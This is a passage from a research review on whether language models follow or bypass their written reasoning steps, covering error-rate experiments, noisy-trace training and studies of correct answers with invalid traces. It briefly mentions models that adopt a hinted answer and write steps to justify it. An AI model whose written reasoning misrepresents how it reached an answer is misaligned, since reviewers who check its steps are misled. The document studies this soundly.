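The mixed phase looks odd, since spreading probability over 97 numbers is close to giving up. It makes more sense in terms of loss. The table works out the answer accuracy and the lowest average loss on the answer token that each strategy could achieve at these error rates, ignoring chance matches between the question and a corrupted step:

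| Strategy | Prediction when the question implies −1 and the step implies 6 | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | Mostly 6 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Mixed | Any of the 97 numbers | 89% | 0.50 |
| Bypassing | Mostly −1 | 99% | 0.10 |

A model that follows wrong steps incurs a high loss each time it puts most of its probability on a wrong answer. Spreading its probability over more answers when the question and the step disagree removes much of that loss without producing more right answers. This matches Wang and colleagues' observation that the model's uncertainty rose and then fell while its training loss fell throughout. Most of the sharp drops in loss came when the model changed strategy.

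The mixed phase may also come before bypassing because it requires less computation. The model has to compute 2 × 9 anyway to write the step. Comparing its own 18 with the written number takes little more computation, whereas bypassing also requires it to carry the 18 forward internally and subtract 19. This explanation is a guess that the experiments don't test.

At these error rates, the best possible predictor would still give the step's answer some probability and would reach an average loss of 0.04. Wang and colleagues report that the model converged to these optimal probabilities. The model therefore ends up bypassing the step almost completely, but not entirely, because the step still slightly affects the probabilities even though it no longer determines the top answer.

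### Other error rates

When questions were less reliable, with 10% of questions and 1% of steps corrupted, the model stayed in the step-following phase after reaching it, and its probabilities again converged to the optimum. Bypassing the steps would have raised its error rate from 1% to 10%, so more training did not make it switch.

With both rates at 10%, the model reached the mixed phase and stayed there until training ended. The paper's main text attributes this to loss, since using the question and the step together gives the lowest loss when they are equally reliable. But the best way to combine them would be to split the probability between the two candidate answers, and the measured probabilities never converged to that split. An appendix suggests instead that the model was stuck at a local minimum or saddle point, where small changes to the parameters bring little or no improvement.

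The calculated losses support the appendix. At equal rates of 10%, the best average loss is about 0.21. Only following the written step gives 0.78, slightly better than the 0.87 a model would get by spreading its guesses evenly over all answers whenever the question and the step disagree. The trained model's loss kept falling during training, so its predictions were probably somewhere between an even spread and the optimum.

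The mixed phase also complicates the main sweep, because it produces a low non-flip rate, just as following does. If a model gives −1 after its own correct step and the 18 is then changed to 25, a mixed-phase model becomes uncertain. Its top answer is then almost arbitrary and will nearly always differ from −1, so the test counts a flip, as it would if the model had computed 25 − 19 = 6. Some of the reliance observed just past ε₂ = ε₁ could therefore come from models that detected a conflict but didn't follow the altered step. The sensitivity score can separate the two better. It was 24.7 for a model that followed clean steps, but a change from near certainty to an even spread over 97 answers would score only about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 97).

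In the mixed phase, the model's answer depends on whether the written step is consistent with the question, so a reviewer who approves the step has checked something that affects the answer. But if the step is wrong, the model won't give the answer that the step leads to.

### Signs of an internal consistency check

A model has to represent the disagreement between the question and the step somehow if it is to act differently when they disagree. Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this representation inside the network. They gave the model matched sets of traces, one with correct steps and one with steps that always conflicted with the question, and compared two quantities across the sets. The first was the largest value in the last layer's output at the position where the model produces the answer. The second was the pattern of attention scores in that layer, which govern how much each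 token draws on the others.

Both differences grew sharply and then shrank at the points in training where the model changed strategy. In the runs with a modulus of 83, the difference in the last layer's output grew during the mixed phase and fell steeply as the model moved to bypassing. A plot of the model's internal states over training also changed direction at the transitions between phases.

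Wang and colleagues call this implicit self-verification and think it could be a basis for how larger models check their own work. The measurements show that the network processes consistent and inconsistent traces differently at the time its answers differ most, but they don't identify a mechanism that does the checking. Identifying one would require disabling the relevant part of the network and showing that the model no longer became uncertain when the question and step conflicted.

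The check is also short-lived when steps are much less reliable than questions. Once the model could get the answer from the question, the internal difference between good and bad steps shrank. Developers who hope to detect wrong steps with this signal might find that it fades in the models where they need it most.

### Shortcuts in the question

Some questions can be answered without doing all the work. If a calculation ends with "× 0", the answer is 0 whatever came before. Wang and colleagues used this to test whether shortcuts encourage bypassing. They trained models on examples of the form

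(a − b) × c → d × c → answer

with an even modulus N, such as 38, and compared all test questions with those where c was 0, 2 or N/2. In these cases the answer is more likely than usual to be 0. They conclude that models bypass their steps more when a shortcut is available.

The paper's main text reports a lower non-flip rate on the shortcut questions, which would mean more following. Its figure caption and other measures indicate less following. On shortcut questions, edits to the step changed the answer probabilities less, and wrong steps more often came before right answers.

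However, a model that followed every step perfectly could produce the same results. When c = 0, changing a step from 7 × 0 to 12 × 0 leaves the correct answer at 0, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model bypassed the step. When c = 19 and the modulus is 38, every even d gives 0 and every odd d gives 19, so about half of all changes to d leave the answer unchanged. If the edits change only d and the three values of c are equally common, a model that follows every step perfectly would have a non-flip rate of about 50% on the shortcut questions and about 5% on the full set. The other measures have the same problem, because a model that writes the wrong d and follows it will often still get the right answer.

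Shortcuts may well encourage bypassing, as Wang and colleagues argue. They draw a comparison with language models that adopt an answer hinted at in the prompt and then write steps to justify it. But to show this effect in this task, the experiment would need to compare each model's score with the score a model would get on the same questions if it followed its written steps perfectly.

### Larger models and longer chains

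Wang and colleagues repeated the run at error rates of 0.01 and 0.10 with a five-layer model, which reached the same end state much sooner. Its non-flip rate dropped and then returned to 1 between 5,000 and 10,000 training steps, and it showed no temporary rise in uncertainty. The three-layer model spent far longer in the following and mixed phases. The extra capacity seems to have made the direct calculation easier to learn, so the five-layer model spent less time with following as the best strategy it had found.

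Raising the modulus to 113 as well made the task larger, and all four phases were visible again in the five-layer model. The phases therefore appeared in more than one small network, but their length depended on how hard the task was for the model. The five-layer model is still tiny, and both models learned arithmetic from scratch, whereas a language model that a developer fine-tunes may already be able to do some of the calculations directly.

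The task also has only one intermediate step. In a ten-step chain, a model could bypass one line by working from the line before it, without recalculating everything from the question. The experiments don't show whether each step in such a chain would have its own critical error rate, or whether errors in one step would affect how much the model relies on the others.

A longer chain can also remove the opportunity to bypass. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) studies models that learn individual steps and then have to combine them into a task they have never seen whole, such as translating from English to German after learning only English to French and French to German. The training data never pair a full question with its final answer, so the model has no examples of a direct route. Liang and colleagues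 prove that the error on the whole task is at most the sum of the errors on the steps, multiplied by a factor that doesn't grow with the number of steps. In their experiments, models trained with written steps handled longer combinations than they had seen, while models trained without them failed to learn how the steps fit together. The switch that Wang and colleagues observed requires training examples from which the model can learn the direct route.

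### Related experiments

No study appears to have directly replicated the critical error rate. The closest studies look at related questions, and one of them found the phases in the opposite order.

Noise can also make a model rely less on the right part of its context in a different kind of task. *CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) built a fixed network of variables in which each value is calculated from its "parents", then flipped the sign of each value with a small probability, such as 10%, before using it to calculate the values that depend on it. A transformer learned to predict these values one at a time. In some examples, the values that depended on a variable appeared before the variable itself.

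Unlike the parents, those later values carry information about whether the sign was flipped. Arpit proves that an ideal predictor that uses the later values will have a lower training loss than one that doesn't, but will be worse at recovering the true, unflipped value. Transformers trained in the ordinary way showed the same pattern. As in the arithmetic task, the model used whatever context best predicted the noisy training data, even context that the value wasn't supposed to depend on. This supports the general mechanism behind the critical-rate view but doesn't test the threshold, because the task has no written steps to follow or bypass.

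In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer transformers on error-free traces and found that the models seemed to bypass their traces at first. In one task, the model had to write down several people's heights and then name the tallest person. In another, it had to sort them. Early in training, the models often gave right answers after wrong or contradictory traces. Later, their answers and traces agreed. On harder versions of the tasks, the mismatch was larger and lasted longer.

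That looks like the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found, where models first followed their traces and later bypassed them. Two differences in the training could explain some of the contrast. The data of Pengmei and colleagues had no wrong steps, so nothing in it would push a model to abandon its trace later. Comparing heights may also be easy to do without a trace, since a model trained without traces named the tallest of three unfamiliar people correctly 91% of the time, compared with 96% for one trained with traces.

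The measures also differ. Pengmei and colleagues didn't alter any steps. They took the share of outputs with a right final answer and subtracted the share that were right throughout. In these tasks, a right answer after a wrong trace doesn't necessarily mean the model bypassed the trace. If the model writes Bob's height as 71 inches when it should be 72, and the others are 65 and 68, a model that follows the wrong number will still correctly name Bob as the tallest. A model that has learned only to pick one of three names will also be right a third of the time. For sorting, the answer score gave partial credit but the score for the whole output didn't, which creates a gap between the two even if the model uses every number it writes. An intervention test at each stage of training would show whether the models started out bypassing their traces.

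Both studies agree that whether a model follows or bypasses its written steps can change during training, so testing only the finished model may miss how that behavior developed. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, apply the same idea to models that reason in hidden states without writing their steps down.

Wang and colleagues trained all the models in the critical-rate experiments by next-token prediction and left reinforcement learning for later work. Reinforcement learning could change the threshold. The steps in their training data contain random errors at a fixed rate, but under reinforcement learning the model writes its own steps, and its error rate changes as it improves. A reward for right answers would then favour bypassing only where the model's direct calculation was more reliable than its written one.

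## The view that models tolerate most wrong steps

The critical error rate that Wang and colleagues found applies to local errors in one arithmetic task. Other researchers think the rate matters much less than the kind of error. In their view, a model can learn from traces in which most digits are wrong, as long as the errors are scattered and the rest of the trace still points to the correct next step, but fewer errors can ruin a trace if they spread from step to step. Experiments support this view for answer accuracy, but most did not test whether the models still used their written steps.

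### Noise in arithmetic traces

Havrilla and Iyer were the first to study the question systematically. They fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a 410-million-parameter language model, on 20,000 traces at a time and tested it on 1,000 new problems. The tasks were the four arithmetic operations and finding the median of a list. A program produced the traces by logging its variables as it worked. The trace for 5 + 6 sets x = 5 and y = 6, copies the two digits, records their sum as 11 and sets the carry to 1.

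They separately controlled the share of traces that contained any noise (the step error rate) and the intensity of the noise within each affected trace. Accuracy on addition stayed perfect until every trace was noisy. One likely reason is that the model needs few clean examples. In a separate test, 1,000 clean traces were enough to learn addition perfectly, and a dataset of 20,000 still contains that many at a step error rate of 95%.

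By contrast, models trained on answers without traces lost accuracy linearly as the share of noisy answers rose, reaching zero at 100%.

The more informative runs put noise in every trace and varied its intensity:

| Noise in every trace | Addition | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped digits | Perfect with about 70% of digits flipped, fails at 90% | Median finding and mixed arithmetic decline sooner |
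| Deleted lines | 60% accuracy with three quarters of lines deleted, 91% with all deleted | Median finding is also more sensitive |
| Propagating errors | Fails at intensities above 0.5 | Median finding fails above about 0.3 |

Label-noise theory explains most of the first row. If 70% of digits are flipped, each to one of the nine wrong digits at random, the right digit still appears 30% of the time and each wrong one about 8%. At 90%, all ten digits are equally common, so the model cannot learn which one is right. Addition began to fail at about 75%, fairly close to that limit.

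In median finding, the models usually went wrong on lists with an even number of entries, where they had to average the two middle numbers. They could still sort a list and copy its middle entry, so noise had mainly damaged the averaging step, which needed a harder calculation.

Deleting lines did the most harm when it removed most of the trace but not all of it. The model learned to answer directly when every line was gone, but when three quarters were gone, each trace kept a different few lines, so the model had no consistent procedure to copy.

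Propagating errors did the most damage, but their intensity is the probability that the program corrupts each new value as it computes it, which isn't comparable with the percentage of flipped digits. The chance that ten successive values are all left uncorrupted is under 3% at an intensity of 0.3 and about one in a thousand at 0.5. By the end of a long trace, almost nothing matches the correct calculation. Propagating errors can also make a trace much longer, which Havrilla and Iyer list as another source of harm. Matching the two kinds of noise on length and on the number of wrong tokens would make the comparison fairer.

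Tolerance also depends on having many examples. When Havrilla and Iyer put six traces in a prompt for GPT-4 instead of training on them, its accuracy at addition fell steadily as more of the six contained flipped digits. Six traces are too few for random errors to cancel out, as they do over thousands.

### Traces with flawed reasoning

Flipped digits are an artificial kind of mistake. The experiments in *Shape of Thought* used errors of reasoning in ordinary language. A larger model, Gemma-2-27B, wrote deliberately bad solutions to competition problems, full of invented formulas and false lemmas and all ending in wrong answers. The researchers mixed these with the same model's right-answer traces and fine-tuned the much smaller Gemma-2-2B on the result. The scores are the best that each student reached during training on 500 test problems:

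| Share of traces that are wholly flawed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The decline is close to a straight line, with no sign of a threshold. *Shape of Thought* treats the result with 25% flawed traces as evidence of tolerance because it roughly matches the 17% that the student reached after training on human-written solutions. That 17% is a weak standard of comparison, since before any fine-tuning the student scored 12% when given only the question and 17% when it also saw four worked examples. Training on clean traces added 11 points to the 12%, and making a quarter of the traces flawed removed 5 of those points.

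The human-written solutions are also a poor baseline for measuring the effect of errors because they differ in style from the model-written ones, and style alone can matter. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* found that small models can learn less from a stronger model's polished answers than from their own. The mixtures in the table avoid this problem because one teacher wrote all the traces.

Traces that ended in a wrong answer but were not designed to be bad did less harm. Gemma-2-2B scored 19% after training only on these, compared with 23% for right-answer traces. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, training on wrong-answer traces gave a slightly higher score (40% versus 38%), though each of those training sets had only 594 examples.

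A wrong final answer doesn't reliably indicate how many steps are wrong, which may explain this. The researchers read ten Gemma-2-27B traces with wrong answers and ten with right answers. Six of the traces with wrong answers had only minor problems, and four of those with right answers were fundamentally flawed. One of those four counted the same course selections more than once but happened to reach the correct total, 9.

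Yu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Stepwise-Querying*, separated wrong-answer traces by how much valid reasoning they contained. They fine-tuned four student models for GSM8K on right-answer traces, either alone or mixed with wrong-answer traces. Adding wrong-answer traces with many valid steps raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.5 points, while adding those with few valid steps lowered it for all four students. The gains are small, but the contrast is consistent with the steady decline in *Shape of Thought*, where whole traces were bad.

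Tolerance was much weaker on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player has to reach a target by using each of three or four given numbers once. To make 24 from 3, 5 and 9, for instance, one can write 3 × 5 + 9. Three students trained on right-answer traces scored about twice as high as those trained on wrong-answer ones:

| Student | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16% | 36% |
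| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18% | 34% |

*Shape of Thought* attributes the gap to the exact sequence of operations that Countdown requires. A sound method for a word problem can give a wrong answer because of one arithmetic slip, but in Countdown the sequence of operations is itself the answer, so a trace that misses the target never shows the student a correct solution. The students still learned something from the failures, since before training they could not solve any puzzles without worked examples. The researchers had kept only failed attempts that obeyed the rules, so the traces still showed how to play.

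### Content and structure

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, compared errors inside steps with damage to the way steps fit together. They took 4,618 correct traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that writes long solutions with frequent checking and backtracking. They altered copies of these traces in various ways and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. For one comparison they used the same number of traces with wrong answers instead. The scores are averages over four sets of mathematics problems:

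| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits randomised | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| 100% of digits randomised | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

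The collapse between 70% and 100% is the same effect as in Havrilla and Iyer's additions. When random digits from 0 to 9 replace 70% of the originals, the right digit still appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit 7% of the time. When they replace all of the originals, every digit is equally likely. A model trained on the fully randomized text probably learned to write random numbers, which would explain why it did so much worse than the model with no fine-tuning.

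Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. The structural damage was severe. The last row of the table is the most striking, because each transplanted step was coherent and came from a trace with a correct answer, so a checker who looked at the steps one by one might have found nothing wrong. The student learned to write "Case 2" with no Case 1. After training on shuffled steps, more than 92% of a student's responses opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

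The claim that content hardly matters is harder to judge. Fine-tuning on correct traces added only 9.6 points, and randomising 70% of the digits removed 4.3 of them, nearly half the benefit. But differences of this size may be due to chance. One of the four test sets has only 30 questions, and a single answer there moves the overall average by 0.8 points. Removing a fifth of the sentences containing words like "wait" lowered the score by 4.0 points, while removing half of them lowered it by only 0.4.

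Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, also found that distilled models can learn from the stylistic patterns of reasoning traces, and that they perform comparably even when some of those patterns lead to wrong answers. According to Yu, Wang and Wang, the wrong-answer versions still improved on the base model, though less than the right-answer versions did. Yang, Huang and colleagues, in *The Emperor’s New Reasoning*, ask whether small models gain from fine-tuning mainly by learning the expected format. To the extent that they do, wrong steps would be harmless simply because a false solution can have the same format as a true one.

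### Mistakes followed by corrections

Some errors can improve a model if the trace corrects them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) pretrained models on computer-generated word problems in which each quantity depends on others. The typical mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the values it needs. The researchers inserted these mistakes at a fixed rate per step, and followed each one immediately with a special token meaning "go back" and then a valid step.

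When Ye and colleagues inserted a false start at half of the steps in the training traces, accuracy on problems that need 23 operations rose from 78% to 94%, although the models had trained only on problems that need up to 15. At that rate, nearly every trace of ten or more steps contains a mistake. The comparison slightly favoured the clean traces, because the number of training tokens was fixed and the longer solutions with errors covered fewer problems.

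The models seldom copied the mistakes. When the false-start rate in training was 20%, they averaged fewer than 0.3 false starts per test problem. The researchers again attribute this to the wrong steps varying while valid steps recurred. Excluding the mistakes from the training loss brought little further benefit.

Ye and colleagues also tested an easier way to make the mistakes. They copied the name of a quantity from later in the solution, inserted it early and retracted it. Some of these quantities could already have been computed at that point, so the trace sometimes retracted a valid step. The effect depended on the error rate. A rate of 10% still raised average accuracy over all tests from 91.8% to 95.5%, but a rate of 50% cut it to 74.6%.

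The benefit also depended on when in training the corrections appeared. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned models trained only on clean solutions, using LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the model's weights. With false starts at 20% of steps, the best LoRA version averaged 92.9%, compared with 96.2% for a model trained on such traces from the start. Retraining all the weights worked. Li and colleagues, however, had no trouble using LoRA to teach a large model to reflect and backtrack, perhaps because its pretraining data already contained many corrections.

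These traces teach the model to disregard certain steps, but they mark those steps, so a reader can see which ones the model has dropped. Havrilla and Iyer's traces contain no such marker, so a model that learns to disregard a flipped digit does so with no sign of it in the trace.

### Tolerance or bypassing

In all of these accuracy tests, the models wrote their own steps, and nobody altered them. A model that had learned to ignore its steps would therefore look just as tolerant as one that used them.

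The model may have bypassed its written steps in the addition task. Havrilla and Iyer never corrupted the questions, so the prompt error rate was zero. By the odds calculation for local errors, a model that minimises loss should then rely on the question over the step at any step error rate, if it can answer directly. For addition it mostly could, since the model trained with every line deleted still got 91% right. Median finding and multiplication are harder to do without a trace, and they were also more sensitive to noise in the traces. Havrilla and Iyer instead attribute this sensitivity to the harder traces leaving out more of their intermediate calculations. Both explanations fit the accuracy figures.

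Li and colleagues' model is less likely to have bypassed its written steps completely on the hardest problems they tested. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students, it solved 17% of the problems before fine-tuning and 30% after training on traces with 70% of digits randomised. It is unlikely to have worked out the additional answers from the questions in a single pass, but nobody altered its steps to check which ones it used.

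Havrilla and Iyer suggest a middle course, in which the model uses several earlier steps and relies less on any one of them. In their example, a model solving a linear equation has an error in the third line. That line alone would lead to a wrong fourth line, but the first two lines still point to the correct fourth line and can outweigh the third.

The damage from propagating errors gives this idea some support. Each line after a propagating error is correct given the corrupted value, so a model that used only the latest value should still be able to learn the rule for the next step. If it also uses earlier lines, they will contradict the later ones. But the longer traces and the rapid build-up of errors could also have caused the damage.

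Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, studied the internals of small transformers trained on a different task, updating a running state. One version of the task is addition modulo 60, where the inputs 20, 50 and 7 produce the states 20, 10 and 17. The researchers changed a written state and checked whether the model still produced the correct next one. If they change the 10 to 33, a model that follows the written state will write 40, and a model that bypasses it will write 17.

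A model trained on clean traces ignored errors in older states but got only 1.7% of next states right when the latest state was false. It evidently was not consulting the older states. After training on traces with false latest states, its accuracy on the same test rose to 89.6%. By the definition used here, the model had learned to bypass the latest step, although accuracy alone would suggest that it had become tolerant of errors.

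Noisy training had led the model to bypass the written step by using its own earlier computation, rather than by going all the way back to the question. Before writing each state, a transformer computes it internally at the position of the previous token, and that result remains even if someone then changes the written state. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the final layer from reading that earlier position, the correct next state almost disappeared from the model's internal activity, where a simple classifier had been able to read it more than 90% of the time. The same block made little difference to the model trained on clean traces.

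This is the best evidence so far on how models tolerate wrong steps, but it compares only clean and noisy training, so it doesn't show how reliance on the steps changes with the error rate. It also doesn't show that several steps can override one, since blocking a single position was enough to break the calculation.

Changing one step can't settle whether Havrilla and Iyer's models consult several steps or bypass them all, because both predict that the answer will stay the same. The tester has to change several steps together, so that they agree with each other and conflict with the question. Suppose the question is 3 × 4 + 5 − 2 and the model must answer immediately after two written steps:

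| What the model sees | Follows the latest step | Consults several steps | Bypasses the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original steps: 12 + 5 − 2, then 17 − 2 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Latest step changed: 12 + 5 − 2, then 20 − 2 | 18 | 15 | 15 |
| Both steps changed: 15 + 5 − 2, then 20 − 2 | 18 | 18 | 15 |
| Question changed to 4 × 4 + 5 − 2, original steps kept | 15 | 15 | 19 |

The third and fourth rows separate consulting from bypassing only if two steps that agree with each other outweigh the question, which may not hold for a model that relies heavily on the question. A longer trace would help because the tester could change progressively more steps. A model that weighs its steps against the question should switch its answer once enough of them have changed, while a model that bypasses them should never switch.

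Blocking the model's access to the question would be a useful second test, but the block would have to cover more than the question's own tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that on longer problems their model copied information about the inputs to the punctuation mark before the first written state and read it from there.

Pythia-410m is small enough that researchers could repeat these tests on it at each noise intensity, from clean traces up to 70% of digits flipped. If its addition accuracy stayed perfect but its answers no longer changed even after coordinated changes to the steps, then Havrilla and Iyer would have measured bypassing rather than tolerance.

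## The view that correct traces do not secure reliance

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his co-authors doubt that developers can prevent bypassing just by training on correct traces, as they could if it began only above a critical error rate. In three studies, they trained models on traces that a program could check. Models trained only on correct traces still wrote invalid ones, and models trained on irrelevant traces sometimes answered just as well. The studies show that accurate answers do not always go with valid traces. They are weaker evidence about whether the answers depend on the written steps, because the researchers did not alter a model's steps to see whether its answer changed.

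### The case against reading traces as thoughts

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, start from how developers train reasoning models. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a right answer regardless of the text before it, so the reward doesn't require that text to be a sound derivation. When a model writes "aha", the only change for its next step is one more token in its context, but readers assume the model uses such phrases as a person would while solving a problem.

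They suggest thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt that makes a right answer more likely:

$$P\big(\text{Sol}(\text{LLM}(T + PA),\, T)\big) > P\big(\text{Sol}(\text{LLM}(T),\, T)\big)$$

Here T is the task, PA is the added text, and Sol is whether the output solves the task. The added text doesn't have to be true or even readable. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati compares this text to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory.

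Kambhampati and colleagues make a narrower claim than their paper's title suggests. It concerns what a reader can learn from a trace, and they exempt research into how the tokens help the model. Their position is compatible with high causal reliance, because a model could depend on every token it writes even if a reader learned nothing from them. They accept that some passages may turn out to be readable, but think that users can't count on it. In an experiment they cite from their own group, showing people a trace or a summary of it made them more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong.

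### Search traces for mazes

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, chose a task in which every line of a trace has an exact meaning. The model sees a 30 × 30 grid with walls, a start and a goal, and has to output a path. The training traces are logs of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found and a closed list of cells it has finished with. At each turn it takes the open cell with the lowest value of

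$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. The line "create 1 4 c1 c2" records that A* put the cell (1, 4) on the open list, one move from the start and an estimated two from the goal. A "close" line records that it has finished with a cell.

To check a trace, a program replays it on its own two lists. It rejects the whole trace if even one line enters a wall or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects a trace that never reaches the goal or that leads to a different path from the model's answer.

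Valmeekam and colleagues trained models from scratch on 500,000 mazes. They used the design of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which a smaller vocabulary reduced to about 380 million parameters. One model saw only the mazes and their solutions, and another also saw the correct A* logs. For a third, they swapped the logs between problems, so that each maze came with its own correct path but the log of an unrelated maze. The training mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which makes mazes without loops, and each test set had 1,000 mazes:

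| Training traces | Right paths, Wilson mazes | Valid traces among those | Right paths, depth-first mazes | Right paths, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The swapped model wrote logs for other mazes and then solved the maze it was given. Its training logs contained no information about the right path, so it must have derived the path from the maze description. It therefore seems to have bypassed the content of its trace.

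The rise in accuracy from 10% to 83% with irrelevant logs is harder to explain. The extra tokens may give the model more room to compute before it answers. Alternatively, the benefit may come entirely from training, since the model can learn which cells are neighbours and how a search spreads even from another maze's log. Making the trained model answer without writing a log could separate these explanations. If accuracy fell back toward 10%, writing the tokens would be helping the model answer.

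The gap was larger for models trained on a second kind of maze, with loops and open areas. On new mazes of that kind, the correct-trace model found 56.2% of paths and the swapped model found 89.1%. A repeat with different starting weights gave 64.9% and 86.8%, respectively.

Reinforcement learning on correct paths then raised the accuracy of the correct-trace model for these looped mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its right answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The most common new error was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list. A model could make that error by leaving out a line it no longer needed, so its answer might still have depended on the remaining lines.

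In the one experiment on a pretrained model, the content of the trace seems to have helped a great deal. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes, with the logs written out in English, and found the results broadly consistent with those of the other experiments. But the model solved 99.7% of Wilson mazes after training with no traces, so that comparison could hardly show whether traces mattered. On the harder depth-first mazes, it scored 78.2% with no traces, 76.6% with swapped traces and 99.3% with correct ones, and every right answer after training on correct traces had a valid trace.

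### Wrong facts before right answers

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested the same idea on questions about passages. One passage lists a man's jobs and their dates, and the question asks where else he worked while employed at Haigazian University. The trace first names the type of question (here, two events where one happens "during" the other), then quotes the fact that answers it, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975.

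For the incorrect traces, Bhambri and colleagues chose a wrong question type and a wrong fact but kept the right answer. They fine-tuned two small models on three datasets:

| Dataset | Student | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA (overlapping events) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| MARCO (web search questions) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
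| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI (short logic stories) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Correct traces beat incorrect ones in three of the six rows. In four rows, the student did better with no trace than with correct traces, so these tasks mostly didn't require written steps.

One output shows bypassing without any intervention. After training on incorrect traces, the Llama student wrote a trace that identified the fact about a job at the Royal Air Force College Cranwell as the one needed, then answered "History Museum of Armenia". That answer doesn't appear in the quoted fact, so the student must have taken it from the passage.

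The overall figures for CoTemp QA are less convincing. The paper reports that students trained on wrong facts still quoted the right one in 57% and 74% of cases, so the training had only partly corrupted their traces. The bAbI comparison avoids this problem because the students never quoted the right facts and still answered 86% and 95% of questions correctly.

Bhambri and colleagues also ran a chi-squared test on the students trained with incorrect traces and found no significant link between a correct trace and a correct answer. They conclude that the two are independent, but a non-significant result doesn't establish independence. We would also expect independence in students whose training traces had nothing to do with the answers. The test doesn't tell us about students trained on correct traces.

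A separate survey asked 100 people to rate four kinds of trace. They rated the long traces written by DeepSeek-R1 lowest for readability and the short two-step traces highest. Yet student models trained on the DeepSeek-R1 traces were generally the most accurate, which is a practical problem for anyone who wants the same trace to train a model well and be easy to read.

### Checkable grade-school problems

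Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, provide the most detailed evidence. They used iGSM, the same generated word problems on which Ye and colleagues studied mistakes and corrections. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, and all arithmetic is modulo 23. One asks how many organs a salt marsh has, and its trace runs:

- Ilea per manatee: w = 18
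- Manatees per salt marsh: A = 3 + w = 21
- Salivary glands per manatee: Q = A = 21
- Organs per manatee: m = Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16
- Organs per salt marsh: z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 14

A program checks that each line uses the right quantities for the problem and only ones defined earlier, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the trace ends with the quantity in the question. If the fourth line read m = A + w, the result would be the same, since A and Q are both 21, but the trace would be invalid because A, the number of manatees per marsh, is the wrong quantity to add.

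Puduppully and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. The "clean" model saw only valid traces with no unnecessary steps. They tested it on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty. The last two columns here follow from their counts:

| Operations | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace | Invalid traces among all outputs | Right answers among invalid traces |
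|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 41% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 19.8% | 32% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 57.6% | 32% |

The rise from 0.5% to 31.6% is the paper's main result. On problems longer than any in training, a right answer became much weaker evidence of a valid trace, even though the training data contained no invalid traces. At 23 operations, about half of the invalid traces with right answers had no mistakes in form or arithmetic, so a reader could have caught them only by comparing each line with the problem.

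But the last column shows that the answers didn't become less dependent on the traces. Invalid traces led to right answers about a third of the time at both 20 and 23 operations, and slightly more often at 15, where there were only 49 such traces. The number of invalid traces the model wrote did change. Valid traces were still usually followed by right answers, 99.5% of the time at 15 operations and 93.7% at 23.

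Most importantly for the question of bypassing, Puduppully and colleagues recorded how the right answers survived. At 23 operations, 377 of the 750 invalid traces contained a step that used the wrong quantities:

| What happened after the wrong step | Traces |
|---|---|
| The wrong quantity or result had the same value as the right one | 234 |
| The model later multiplied the wrong value by zero | 119 |
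| The wrong value carried through but happened to give the right answer | 20 |
| The model never used the wrong value again | 4 |

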